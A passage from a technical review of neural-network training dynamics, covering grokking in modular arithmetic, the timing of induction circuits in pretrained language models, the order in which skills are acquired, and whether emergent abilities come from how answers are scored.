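with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did worse than chance. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

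They used this circuit to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the training loss when only those five are missing, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them. Together, the two measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting the examples without the circuit.
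- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss stay flat. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall.
- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised solution fades, and test loss suddenly drops.

The circuit therefore forms well before test accuracy jumps, but at first the remains of the memorised solution outweigh it on unseen pairs. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that SGD moves randomly among weights that fit the training data until it reaches some that generalise. Each step also used the whole training set, so the choice of batches couldn't have been the source of such random movement.

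These measures can't forecast the jump, because the key frequencies vary between runs and Nanda and colleagues identified them from finished networks. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tested a signal that requires no knowledge of the circuit. It compares the distance between the network's internal representations of different answers with the spread among inputs that share an answer. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the signal crossed its threshold an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. But it gave little indication of exactly when the jump would come. In another five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the warning ranged from 7% to 99%.

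### What sets the length of the delay

The delay shrinks and eventually disappears as the amount of training data increases. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. They generalised after a delay with 30% to 50%, and immediately with 60% or more. In Golwala's single runs with modulus 97, raising the share from 20% to 30% cut the wait from 15,800 steps to 3,800, but raising it to 40% only reduced the wait to 3,000.

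The delay also depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment it removed 0.1% per step, so a weight would halve in about 693 steps if gradient updates didn't maintain it. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the circuit needs the same weights however many pairs there are, which would explain why more data helps. Networks without weight decay or another form of regularisation never generalised.

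The number of examples and their share of all possible pairs both seem to matter. With modulus 401, networks trained on 10% of the pairs never generalised, even though 10% is about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as in the main experiment. Networks trained on 20% generalised with no delay.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns the weight-decay explanation into a formula. If the size of the weights shrinks exponentially at rate γ, going from the memorised solution's size V₁ to the general solution's size V₂ takes

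ln(V₁/V₂) / γ

steps. At 0.1% per step, a tenfold difference takes about 2,300 steps and a hundredfold difference about 4,600. Exponential shrinkage fitted all 20 runs on modular multiplication closely. But in 15 runs on sparse parity the weights grew instead, and the networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, or slightly before.

Golwala changed the training settings in three runs when the warning signal crossed its threshold. Without any change, the jump came about 900 steps later on average. Cutting weight decay to a tenth extended the delay to 11,600 steps, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented the jump in two of the three runs. The result needs replication because Golwala also describes restoring the original settings after 500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with such a long delay.

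### Methods that shorten it

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to speed up grokking in fully connected networks. The paper's own method, GrokAlign, penalises networks whose outputs change sharply when the inputs change slightly. Grokfast amplifies the slowly varying part of the gradient. OrthoGrad removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights. This table gives the number of passes through the training data before the network generalised, averaged over ten starting points.

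| Task | Standard training | GrokAlign | OrthoGrad | Grokfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 59 (20% of runs succeeded) | 148 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 242 | 1,629 (90% succeeded) |
| Handwritten digits, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 2,570 | 2,230 |
| Handwritten digits, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | none succeeded | 7,300 (10% succeeded) |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 | none succeeded | 251 |

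GrokAlign was between 1.5 and 20 times faster than standard training. Its penalty takes extra computation at every step, so the smallest gains might disappear when measured in computing time. None of Grokfast's gains was statistically significant, although *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) cites earlier reports that this kind of filtering sped up training by orders of magnitude. It also cites a speed-up of up to 6.3 times from keeping a network's internal activations close to a sphere. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which modifies the gradient step, reports high accuracy on modular addition and multiplication after a few passes. Because results differ so much between set-ups, a single speed-up figure is an unreliable guide to other tasks.

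### Rival explanations, and whether grokking matters

Walker and colleagues favour the explanation that a network first fits the data using nearly fixed internal features and only later learns better ones. In another account, the final layer fits the training set quickly, but the representations in earlier layers improve slowly, and the network generalises only once they have improved. Under either explanation, weight decay could be what keeps the features changing after the loss is low. A third proposal attributes grokking to optimiser instabilities, which could produce it without explicit regularisation.

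*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking hardly matters in practice. It typically appears on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the datasets grow. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the starting weights, but known studies that left the weights at their usual scale found ordinary generalisation. Attempts to observe grokking in realistic settings have failed, and even on arithmetic the sudden improvement looks less dramatic when measured by loss than by accuracy.

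This is a good reason not to expect a language model that has stopped improving on a task to grok it with more training. Jeffares and van der Schaar still see some value in grokking as a test case for broader theories. Nanda and colleagues' experiment shows that a circuit can grow for thousands of steps while training and test loss are both flat, and this result holds even if grokking is rare.

### Using each example twice

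For the single-index models discussed earlier, online SGD needs far more than d examples when the information exponent is 3 or more. Taking two gradient steps on each example can remove much of this excess. The second step lets the learner use the label in a different way, although it adds no new information.

Suppose a neuron has weights w and response σ, and the loss is minus the product of its output and the label y. A step with learning rate η on an example x adds η × y × σ′(w · x) × x to the weights. If the learner then looks at the same example again, the neuron's input w · x has changed by

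η × y × σ′(w · x) × |x|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squares of the d inputs, or about d. The second step multiplies y by a slope that now also depends on y. The update therefore includes a term of order ηd × y², as if the learner were also training on the squared label. A fresh example in the second step would have its own label, so this term would not arise.

The squared label can be much easier to learn from. Squaring the earlier example, f(z) = z³ − 3z, lowers its information exponent from 3 to 2 because the square is correlated with z². The average of (z³ − 3z)² × (z² − 1) is 36 rather than zero. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. With suitable settings, SGD that uses each example twice can learn any polynomial target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

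Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that the benefit depends on the learning rate of the first step. For z³ − 3z, the number of examples needed is of the order of the smaller of d² and

d / (ηd)².

With d = 1,000 and ηd = 1, training needs about 1,000 examples. With ηd = 0.1 it needs 100,000, and with ηd at about 0.03 it needs a million, as many as online SGD. At any smaller learning rate, the squared term is too weak to help. This may explain why the best known guarantees for training with infinitely small steps still depend on the information exponent, even though such training reuses the whole dataset continuously.

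The label must enter the update twice. Tsiolis and colleagues also designed a method that updates the output weight, then uses its new value to update the neuron's input weights on the same example. In a 50-dimensional simulation with z³ − 3z, the number of examples this method needed stayed constant as the learning rate η rose to a critical value, then fell in proportion to 1/η².

The proofs assume that inputs are normally distributed and that weights are rescaled after every step. They also don't help with parity, because its labels are +1 or −1. Squaring these labels always gives 1, and any other transformation only rescales them and adds a constant.

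### When repetition causes overfitting

Repeating invented biographies helped Gu and colleagues' models because each fact had one right answer. In ordinary text, many words could follow a given phrase, and the training data may include only one or two of them. More passes over the same data can't reveal the others and may lower the probability the model assigns to them.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Forking*. They added lookup tables to a small transformer, with separate learned entries for recent pairs and triples of tokens. Training and validation loss fell together during the first pass through the data, then suddenly separated at step 337, when the second pass began. The gap widened at each later pass, but stayed small when the model was trained without the tables.

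Rare phrases caused a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose a phrase appears once in the training data, followed by "river", though "lake" would have been equally likely. Each pass raises the probability of "river" and lowers that of other continuations. If the probability of "lake" halves each time, its loss rises by 0.69 per pass. From the second pass on, Yu and colleagues stopped training on what follows a random 2% of three-token phrases. The gap for those phrases grew by 0.007 during the second pass, compared with 1.018 when training on them continued. Without the tables, repetition improved predictions of continuations that had never followed a phrase in training, apparently because training on one phrase also improved predictions for related phrases.

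More distinct text reduced the problem. With about a billion tokens per pass, the gap was only 0.13 after the second pass and 0.22 after the third. But when Yu and colleagues further trained a model from that larger dataset on a much smaller one for five passes, the gap reached 2.46 on similar text, 0.92 on code and 0.68 on mathematics. Freezing the lookup table reduced these gaps to 0.34, 0.20 and 0.16. Most of these experiments used a single seed, and the tables are not a standard part of language models. Earlier work cited by Yu and colleagues found that ordinary language models can benefit from several passes over a limited dataset.

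## When circuits appear during language-model pretraining

Predicting pretraining text requires thousands of skills that differ in frequency and difficulty, so researchers can't use the formulas for parities and single-index models to predict how long each skill takes to appear. Instead, they test the saved checkpoints from finished runs and find the first one that passes.

### Dating a skill from saved checkpoints

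Baherwani and colleagues use binary search to find the first of Pythia's 154 checkpoints that succeeds. They start by testing the last checkpoint. If it passes, they test one from the middle, discard the half that can't contain the first success, and repeat, which takes about eight more tests.

The gaps between checkpoints can also hide how gradual a change was. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training. Barez and colleagues estimate that this stretch ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in that study's models. At Pythia's batch size, this would be about steps 1,200 to 2,400, which contain only one saved checkpoint. A skill that grew steadily over 900 steps between two checkpoints could look the same as one that appeared in a single step.

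Some models have no public checkpoints from early in training. The first public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and after 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model. If a skill is already present in the first public checkpoint, researchers know only that it appeared earlier.

When a circuit seems to appear also depends on the test. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th to measure how much the model gains from the extra context. This difference changed abruptly as induction heads formed, although the overall loss showed only a small bump.

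When an easy skill is enough for most questions on a test, the overall score can also hide whether a model has learned a harder one. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a small transformer on algebra problems whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. With 200 solved examples in the sequence, copying an earlier answer was enough for about 90% of questions. Accuracy on questions that copying couldn't answer stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

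### The same skill in fifty training runs

Baherwani and colleagues measured when several skills appeared during the training of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten runs of each size, each with a different seed. Each test used a single prompt. In the repetition test, the prompt was a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model passed once it ranked the missing token as the most likely to come next.

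At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to repeat the string by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some did. Successful runs of the same size learned it at widely varying times, but larger models learned it earlier on average. If those averages leave out the failed runs, they understate the larger models' advantage, because most of the failures were at the small sizes.

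The probability of the correct token stayed very small until the skill appeared, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. The jump therefore took at most about 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens.

Three other tests gave similar results. In one, the model had to complete the word "attention" after seeing it earlier, which even small models learned early. In another, it had to give the next entry in a numbered list. The hardest was indirect object identification, in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Most runs lacked this skill even at about the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

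Baherwani and colleagues tested several strings and found that the same model learned to copy them at different times within a single training run. Only seven of the ten largest models could copy every string by the end of training. In those seven, the attention heads that mattered for one string overlapped with those for another by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. The suggested explanation is that a model may learn how to copy before it learns to recognise every situation in which it should copy.

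### Giving a model its later attention patterns

To find out what was missing just before a skill appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded which positions each attention head attended to. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier model, but made one head use its attention pattern from the later model. They left everything else the same, including the information the head passed on from each position.

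They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that changed mainly by attending more to the first token of the text. Such heads, called attention sinks, often develop in models and explain little about any one skill.

Giving the earlier model the later model's attention patterns for the top 16 heads together raised its performance most of the way to the later model's. Using fewer heads helped less. In the repetition task, two of the important heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to specific tokens, one to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. They resemble the two parts of an induction circuit, each of which makes the other more useful.

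This is good evidence that the rest of the network was almost ready and that the heads weren't yet attending to the right positions. But in a copying task, attending to the right position provides most of the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large combined effect more likely. And since the earlier model was at most 1,000 steps behind, the result doesn't show how ready the rest of the network was much earlier in the plateau.

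### What makes an attention pattern hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues designed two artificial tasks that have one. In one, the linear map task, a model reads S random bits and has to predict S more, each of which is the parity of s particular bits from the first group. The choice of bits stays fixed throughout training.

With S = 16 and s = 3, this amounts to sixteen sparse parity problems at once. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned them separately, and the loss on each stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads together shifted from nearly uniform attention to focusing on the relevant bits. With other random seeds, the model learned the problems in different orders and at different times.

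The model could learn any version of the task with 8 bits. With 16 bits, it struggled most when each answer depended on about half of them. With 32 bits, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations probably explains part of this, since there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. Attending to all the bits is also close to the uniform attention that heads start with.

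The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. With 16 bits, eight of them relevant, an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps. With the bonus, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps and without a plateau, so computing the parity was easy once the heads attended to the right bits.

The other task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that update by a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The model is given 16 successive rows produced by one of 256 rules, so it must also infer the rule. The correct attention pattern always covers the same three neighbouring cells in the previous row, but those cells make up a smaller share of the tokens when rows are longer.

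The plateau grew multiplicatively with the length of the row. With 512 cells per row, or 8,192 tokens per example, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Part of the slowdown may be due to having fewer examples per batch, since the number of tokens per batch stayed fixed as the rows got longer.

Changing the number of rules or colours usually had no effect on the plateau. With very few rows, the model had too little evidence to identify the rule, so adding a few shortened the plateau. Adding more after that lengthened it by making the context longer.

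### More heads, more chances

More attention heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so more heads raise the chance that at least one learns it. This resembles the parallel search that Edelman and colleagues found in wide networks, and it may be one reason why larger language models acquire skills earlier.

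But each head also needs enough dimensions to store information. With the model's width fixed at 128, a model with 128 one-dimensional heads still solved the linear map task quickly, but it learned the cellular automata much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads.

Extra layers can delay the appearance of a capability. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the linear map within 10,000 steps, although one layer was enough. But extra layers helped on cellular automata with many rules, because that task requires several stages of computation.

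Architecture can also change how long a capability takes to appear. MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed connections between positions instead of computing attention for each input, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same three-cell pattern separately at every position.

Both artificial tasks use patterns that depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it appears. The effects of length and number of heads may therefore differ for real language skills.

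Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial data first would make capabilities appear sooner in language models. They trained models with 160 million parameters on sequences of nested brackets or on cellular automata, then on 10 billion tokens of web text, and tested them every ten steps. Both kinds of artificial data made in-context repetition appear earlier, even after counting the extra training. Neither consistently helped with numbered lists, and no model learned the string-copying task within the 5,000 steps of web text. These results are preliminary because there were only four seeds and large variation between runs.

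### When the induction circuit forms

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured when induction circuits formed in three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu gave each model 2,000 random sequences in which a pair of tokens appeared once and the first token of the pair appeared again at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct earlier position was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions.

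The table gives the first tested checkpoint with at least three such heads.

| Model | Total training tokens | Three induction heads by | Share of training | Previous checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion | 2.1% | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 0.8% | 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 0.4% | none |

The circuit therefore forms very early in all three models, but comparing them by share of training is misleading. OLMoE took up to three times as many tokens as Pythia 1B to form the circuit, yet its share is only a fifth as large because its training run was 17 times longer. The circuit could also have formed in OLMoE well before 20 billion tokens, the model's first public checkpoint.

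The date for Pythia's circuit is imprecise too. In a separate calibration, Xu measured the same model at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, and one head already scored 125 times the baseline, so the circuit had at least begun to form by then. The figure of 6 billion tokens partly reflects which checkpoints Xu used for the main comparison.

Xu also looked for an early sign of specialisation by measuring how much each head's output varied across the test sequences. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this measure rose about tenfold by 0.5 billion tokens, when the head still showed no sign of induction. The same rise occurs in heads that later develop other functions, so it indicates that a head is specialising but can't be used to predict which skill it will learn.

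### The skill stays but the heads change

The heads that first carry out induction are often not the ones that do it at the end of training. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the last checkpoint. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 33% for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 29% for OLMoE.

When the circuit appears therefore depends on which heads count. Of the three induction heads in the final OLMo 1B, one passed the threshold score of 50 at 2 billion tokens and two at 10 billion, but all three passed only at the last checkpoint, after 3,048 billion. The third head's final score was 56, so it would never have counted under a threshold of 60.

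In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads dropped from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. Xu tested whether such heads still mattered by switching them off and measuring how often the model completed the repeated pair correctly. In Pythia 1B, switching off the heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed. Switching them off did no harm at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks.

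In OLMoE, however, the head that had fallen from 156 to 1 was still important. Switching it off lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss given that the finished model completed only about 4% to 5% of the random pairs correctly. The head had changed to finding earlier occurrences of the current token, a step that induction depends on, so a search for the standard induction pattern would miss it.

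Each of the three models was trained only once, so another seed might produce a different turnover. But the basic result agrees with earlier work reviewed by Barez and colleagues, in which models keep a skill while the components that carry it out change. A model can therefore gain a skill long before its final circuit is in place.

### A similar order in different models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared the order in which different models acquire skills. They tested ten models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 20 checkpoints, all from the first trillion training tokens.

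Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as translating "hello" into French and putting the result in capitals. A model counted as having acquired a task when its accuracy first passed 80%.

Copying and answering simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came first in all the models. Changing letter case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge. Harder and combined tasks tended to come last, and scores on most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards never rose above zero.

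Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models had different training data, so the order can't be a peculiarity of one dataset. It probably reflects how difficult the tasks are and how often they are needed to predict ordinary text.

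The agreement was much weaker when the researchers dated each skill to the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. The average correlation fell to about 0.5, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task at all, which makes this definition less meaningful.

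But the fixed threshold may also exaggerate the agreement. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order. If two models both fail the same 30 tasks, their orders agree on those tasks, but this doesn't show that the models learn skills in the same order. Part of the 0.81 therefore probably comes from models failing the same tasks.

In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. It appeared before one of them in 19 cases and before both in 3. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple task was to find the first letter of a phrase, while the combined tasks used single words, so the simple task may have been harder. Models might also learn some combinations directly instead of assembling them from the parts the researchers had in mind.

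### Predicting a skill's learning curve

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without using that task's scores. For each task, they took prompts that a model answered correctly and averaged the model's internal state just before its answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers predicted the missing curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose averages were closer to the combined task's.

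Across 26 combined tasks, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. Predicted accuracy was typically off by 7 to 20 percentage points. The prediction for one 7-billion-parameter model was off by less than 2 points on average when the task was to translate French to English and capitalise the result.

Predictions from the simple tasks alone were much less accurate, with a typical error about 13.5 points higher. Knowing when a model had learned the parts was therefore not enough to predict when it would combine them. The full set included tasks very similar to the held-out one, such as the same operation with Spanish instead of French, which must have made prediction easier.

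The method can't yet warn developers about a skill that a model hasn't acquired, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, as well as the other tasks' scores from throughout training. It also left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, including most of those with reversed words. These are the tasks for which someone would most want to know whether the skill would appear soon or never.

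### How a stable order fits with random dates

Liu and colleagues found that skills appear in a stable order, while Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill appears at unpredictable times. Both findings can hold if the typical waits for different skills differ by much more than chance changes the wait for any one skill.

Suppose the time a skill takes to appear varies log-normally between runs, typically by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and independently of other skills. A skill that usually takes ten times as long as another would then appear first in only about 3 runs out of 100,000, while one that usually takes 20% longer would appear first in about 38% of runs. Copying would therefore reliably appear before translation, but two kinds of translation could easily appear in either order.

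A correlation of 0.81 still allows many such swaps. For 91 tasks without ties, it means that a task's positions in the two orders typically differ by about 16 places. The order in one model is therefore not enough to predict which of two neighbouring skills would appear first in another.

Related skills may also appear early or late together. If two skills depend on the same circuit, a run that builds the circuit late will acquire both skills late and in the usual order. One example is Dong's nearly constant ratio between the arrival times of the two induction parts.

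The measured variation in timing between runs also depends on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a study of many Pythia seeds by van der Wal and colleagues, which found that capabilities generally appeared at similar stages in different runs, with some exceptions. These results seem more consistent than Baherwani and colleagues' results, but a benchmark averages over many questions, so early success on some can offset late success on others, whereas a single prompt shows all the variation.

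Chance may matter more for rare skills. Barez and colleagues also describe work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who tracked how well models predicted a million tokens of held-out text during five training runs. The models learned to predict frequent tokens earlier, and the results for these tokens varied less between runs. If the same is true of skills, the order in which later skills appear will vary more between runs than the order of earlier ones.

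### From small open models to the largest ones

These studies can't show how much chance affects the largest models. Baherwani and colleagues' fifty runs all trained models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and training a frontier model ten times with different seeds would be extremely expensive. The repetition skill became reliable at 160 million parameters, but harder skills might still depend on chance in much larger models.

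The order in which skills appear may also change with model size. The order in Pythia 410M had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the order in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 0.71 with the 7-billion one and 0.64 with the 13-billion one. If this decline continues, the order in a small model will poorly predict the order in a model a hundred times larger.

The tests cover only skills that small models can learn, with answers that are usually a word or a number. A skill such as finding a bug in a large program may depend on dozens of circuits, and the delay between learning the parts and using them together could be much longer than for translating a word and capitalising it. If a developer sees such a skill appear after 5 trillion tokens in a single run, they can't tell from that run alone whether the typical wait is 2 trillion tokens or 10 trillion.

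## Sudden gains across model sizes

Many claims about sudden capabilities come from comparing finished models of different sizes and finding that a large model can do something the smaller ones can't. These claims are not about training time. A jump across model sizes can occur without a jump during a single training run, and the reverse is also true.

Suppose a skill appears after 400,000 steps in the smallest of a series of models, each twice the size of the one before, and each doubling in size halves the number of steps needed. If every model trains for 143,000 steps, as in Pythia, the two smallest finish without the skill and the larger ones learn it. A graph of final scores then jumps between the second size and the third, even though the number of steps needed changed smoothly. Training for 250,000 steps would move the jump down one size. If the skill instead appeared abruptly at step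 50,000 in models of every size, the finished models would show no jump.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above that level. By this definition, nobody could predict the ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

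The evidence came from published results for several model families. In most of the tests, a model received a few solved examples and then had to answer a new question. The table gives the model sizes at which some of the abilities appeared.

| Test | Family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
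| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 failed the Word in Context benchmark even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later passed without the architectural change they had proposed.

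Wei and colleagues thought better training data might lower these sizes. They also checked the loss on six tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200. The loss improved with size even among small models whose scores were flat, so the scores did not reflect some of the progress.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 then give scores of about 0.11, 0.35 and 0.60, while the average number of wrong tokens only halves each time, from 2 to 1 to 0.5.

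Small tests make the jump look sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also had only four sizes to test, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a steady gain across that 26-fold gap can look like a jump.

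In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. These may be the most common scores in the collection, which would weaken the evidence that the choice of score makes gains look sudden.

The calculation with p^10 also assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If a model got either every token of an answer right or every token wrong, a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would give an exact-match score of 0.80 too. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts of scoring, not that language models can't have such abilities.

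### What a finer score leaves unexplained

Some jumps remain even when the scoring is finer than right or wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The probability that models assigned to the correct option stayed at chance level and then began to rise, just as accuracy did.

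The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier. But it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to smooth out jumps in another family of models, LaMDA, so part of that smoothness may only reflect less overconfidence.

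The choice of score doesn't explain why a circuit forms abruptly during training. Baherwani and colleagues found sudden shifts in attention in the Pythia runs, and a different score wouldn't smooth them out. Curves across model sizes can still be smooth if they average over many such jumps.

A skill can also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that transformers can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, which increases with the task's difficulty. This threshold exists however the task is scored, but the argument applies only to skills that need many sequential steps of computation.

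*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, examines whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The answer depends on what the score is for. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a pass-or-fail score such as exact match is reasonable for someone who needs working code, but a finer score is better for forecasting when models will write it.

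### Two hundred runs at every size

Almost all of these comparisons used one training run per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size to see how much the results depended on chance.

Zhao and colleagues' two main tasks tested length generalisation, the ability to handle longer problems than any in the training data. In one, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on numbers of 40 digits. The models wrote the answer backwards and had hints marking each digit's position, to make the task feasible. In the other, models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting.

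At many model sizes, the runs' final scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. On the addition task, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size.

The cluster of highly successful runs itself appeared suddenly. On addition, these runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. On the counting task, models with one layer failed at every width, although they were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on. So there is a minimum size, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

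Exact-match scoring does not fully explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously as a model improves, yet the addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out.

Larger models were sometimes less likely to succeed. With four layers, average accuracy on counting fell and then rose again as the researchers added heads. Among runs that scored above 50%, accuracy kept rising with more heads, but fewer runs scored that high at intermediate widths.

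A run counts as failed if it had not succeeded by the end of training, which for addition was at most 30,000 steps. If a run that had not yet succeeded were equally likely to succeed at every step, with a mean wait of M steps, its chance of success within 30,000 steps would be 1 − e^(−30,000/M). Mean waits of 300,000, 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000 steps would give success rates of 10%, 26%, 63% and 95%. A mean wait that falls smoothly as models get larger could therefore explain the gradual rise in success rate. But a network that has fitted the shorter problems perfectly has almost no gradient left, so some failed runs may never succeed, however long they train.

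### How one run per size creates a threshold

Suppose a run's probability of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A successful run scores 90 on a test and a failed run scores 5. The average over many runs rises steadily, from 13.5 at the smallest size to 81.5 at the largest.

A researcher who trains only one model of each size sees five scores, each either 5 or 90. There is a 57% chance that the scores show a single jump, with failures at all smaller sizes and successes at all larger ones. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, so another laboratory repeating the experiment might well find a different threshold. In another 41% of cases the scores go up and down, which could make it look as if larger models sometimes do worse on the task.

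Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this by joining the counting runs that shared a seed into one curve across sizes. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 gave an almost straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 curves, so typical ones would differ less.

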